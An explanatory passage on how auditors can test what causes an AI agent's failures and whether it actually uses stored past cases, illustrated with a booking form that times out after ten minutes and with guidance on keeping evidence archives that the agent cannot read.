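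A second case can narrow down the possible causes. If two bookings differ only in how long the form stayed open, and only one failed, the delay is the most likely cause. Systems such as Hippo that attempt a task several times produce such pairs as they work. But one of the outcomes may be due to chance, as in the experiment where agents blamed a reliable tool for a random failure, so the auditor should repeat both cases before trusting the difference.

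Similarity to a past case also doesn't prove that the agent used it. As with a lesson, an auditor has to delete or alter the case and watch what the agent does next. If developers want cases only as evidence, they can keep them in an archive that the agent never reads, so it can't copy old mistakes from them. An archive takes up storage and may hold customers' private data, so some developers will need to keep excerpts instead of full logs. For the booking lesson, a useful excerpt would include the times at which the agent opened and submitted the form, because the actions alone wouldn't show the ten-minute limit.
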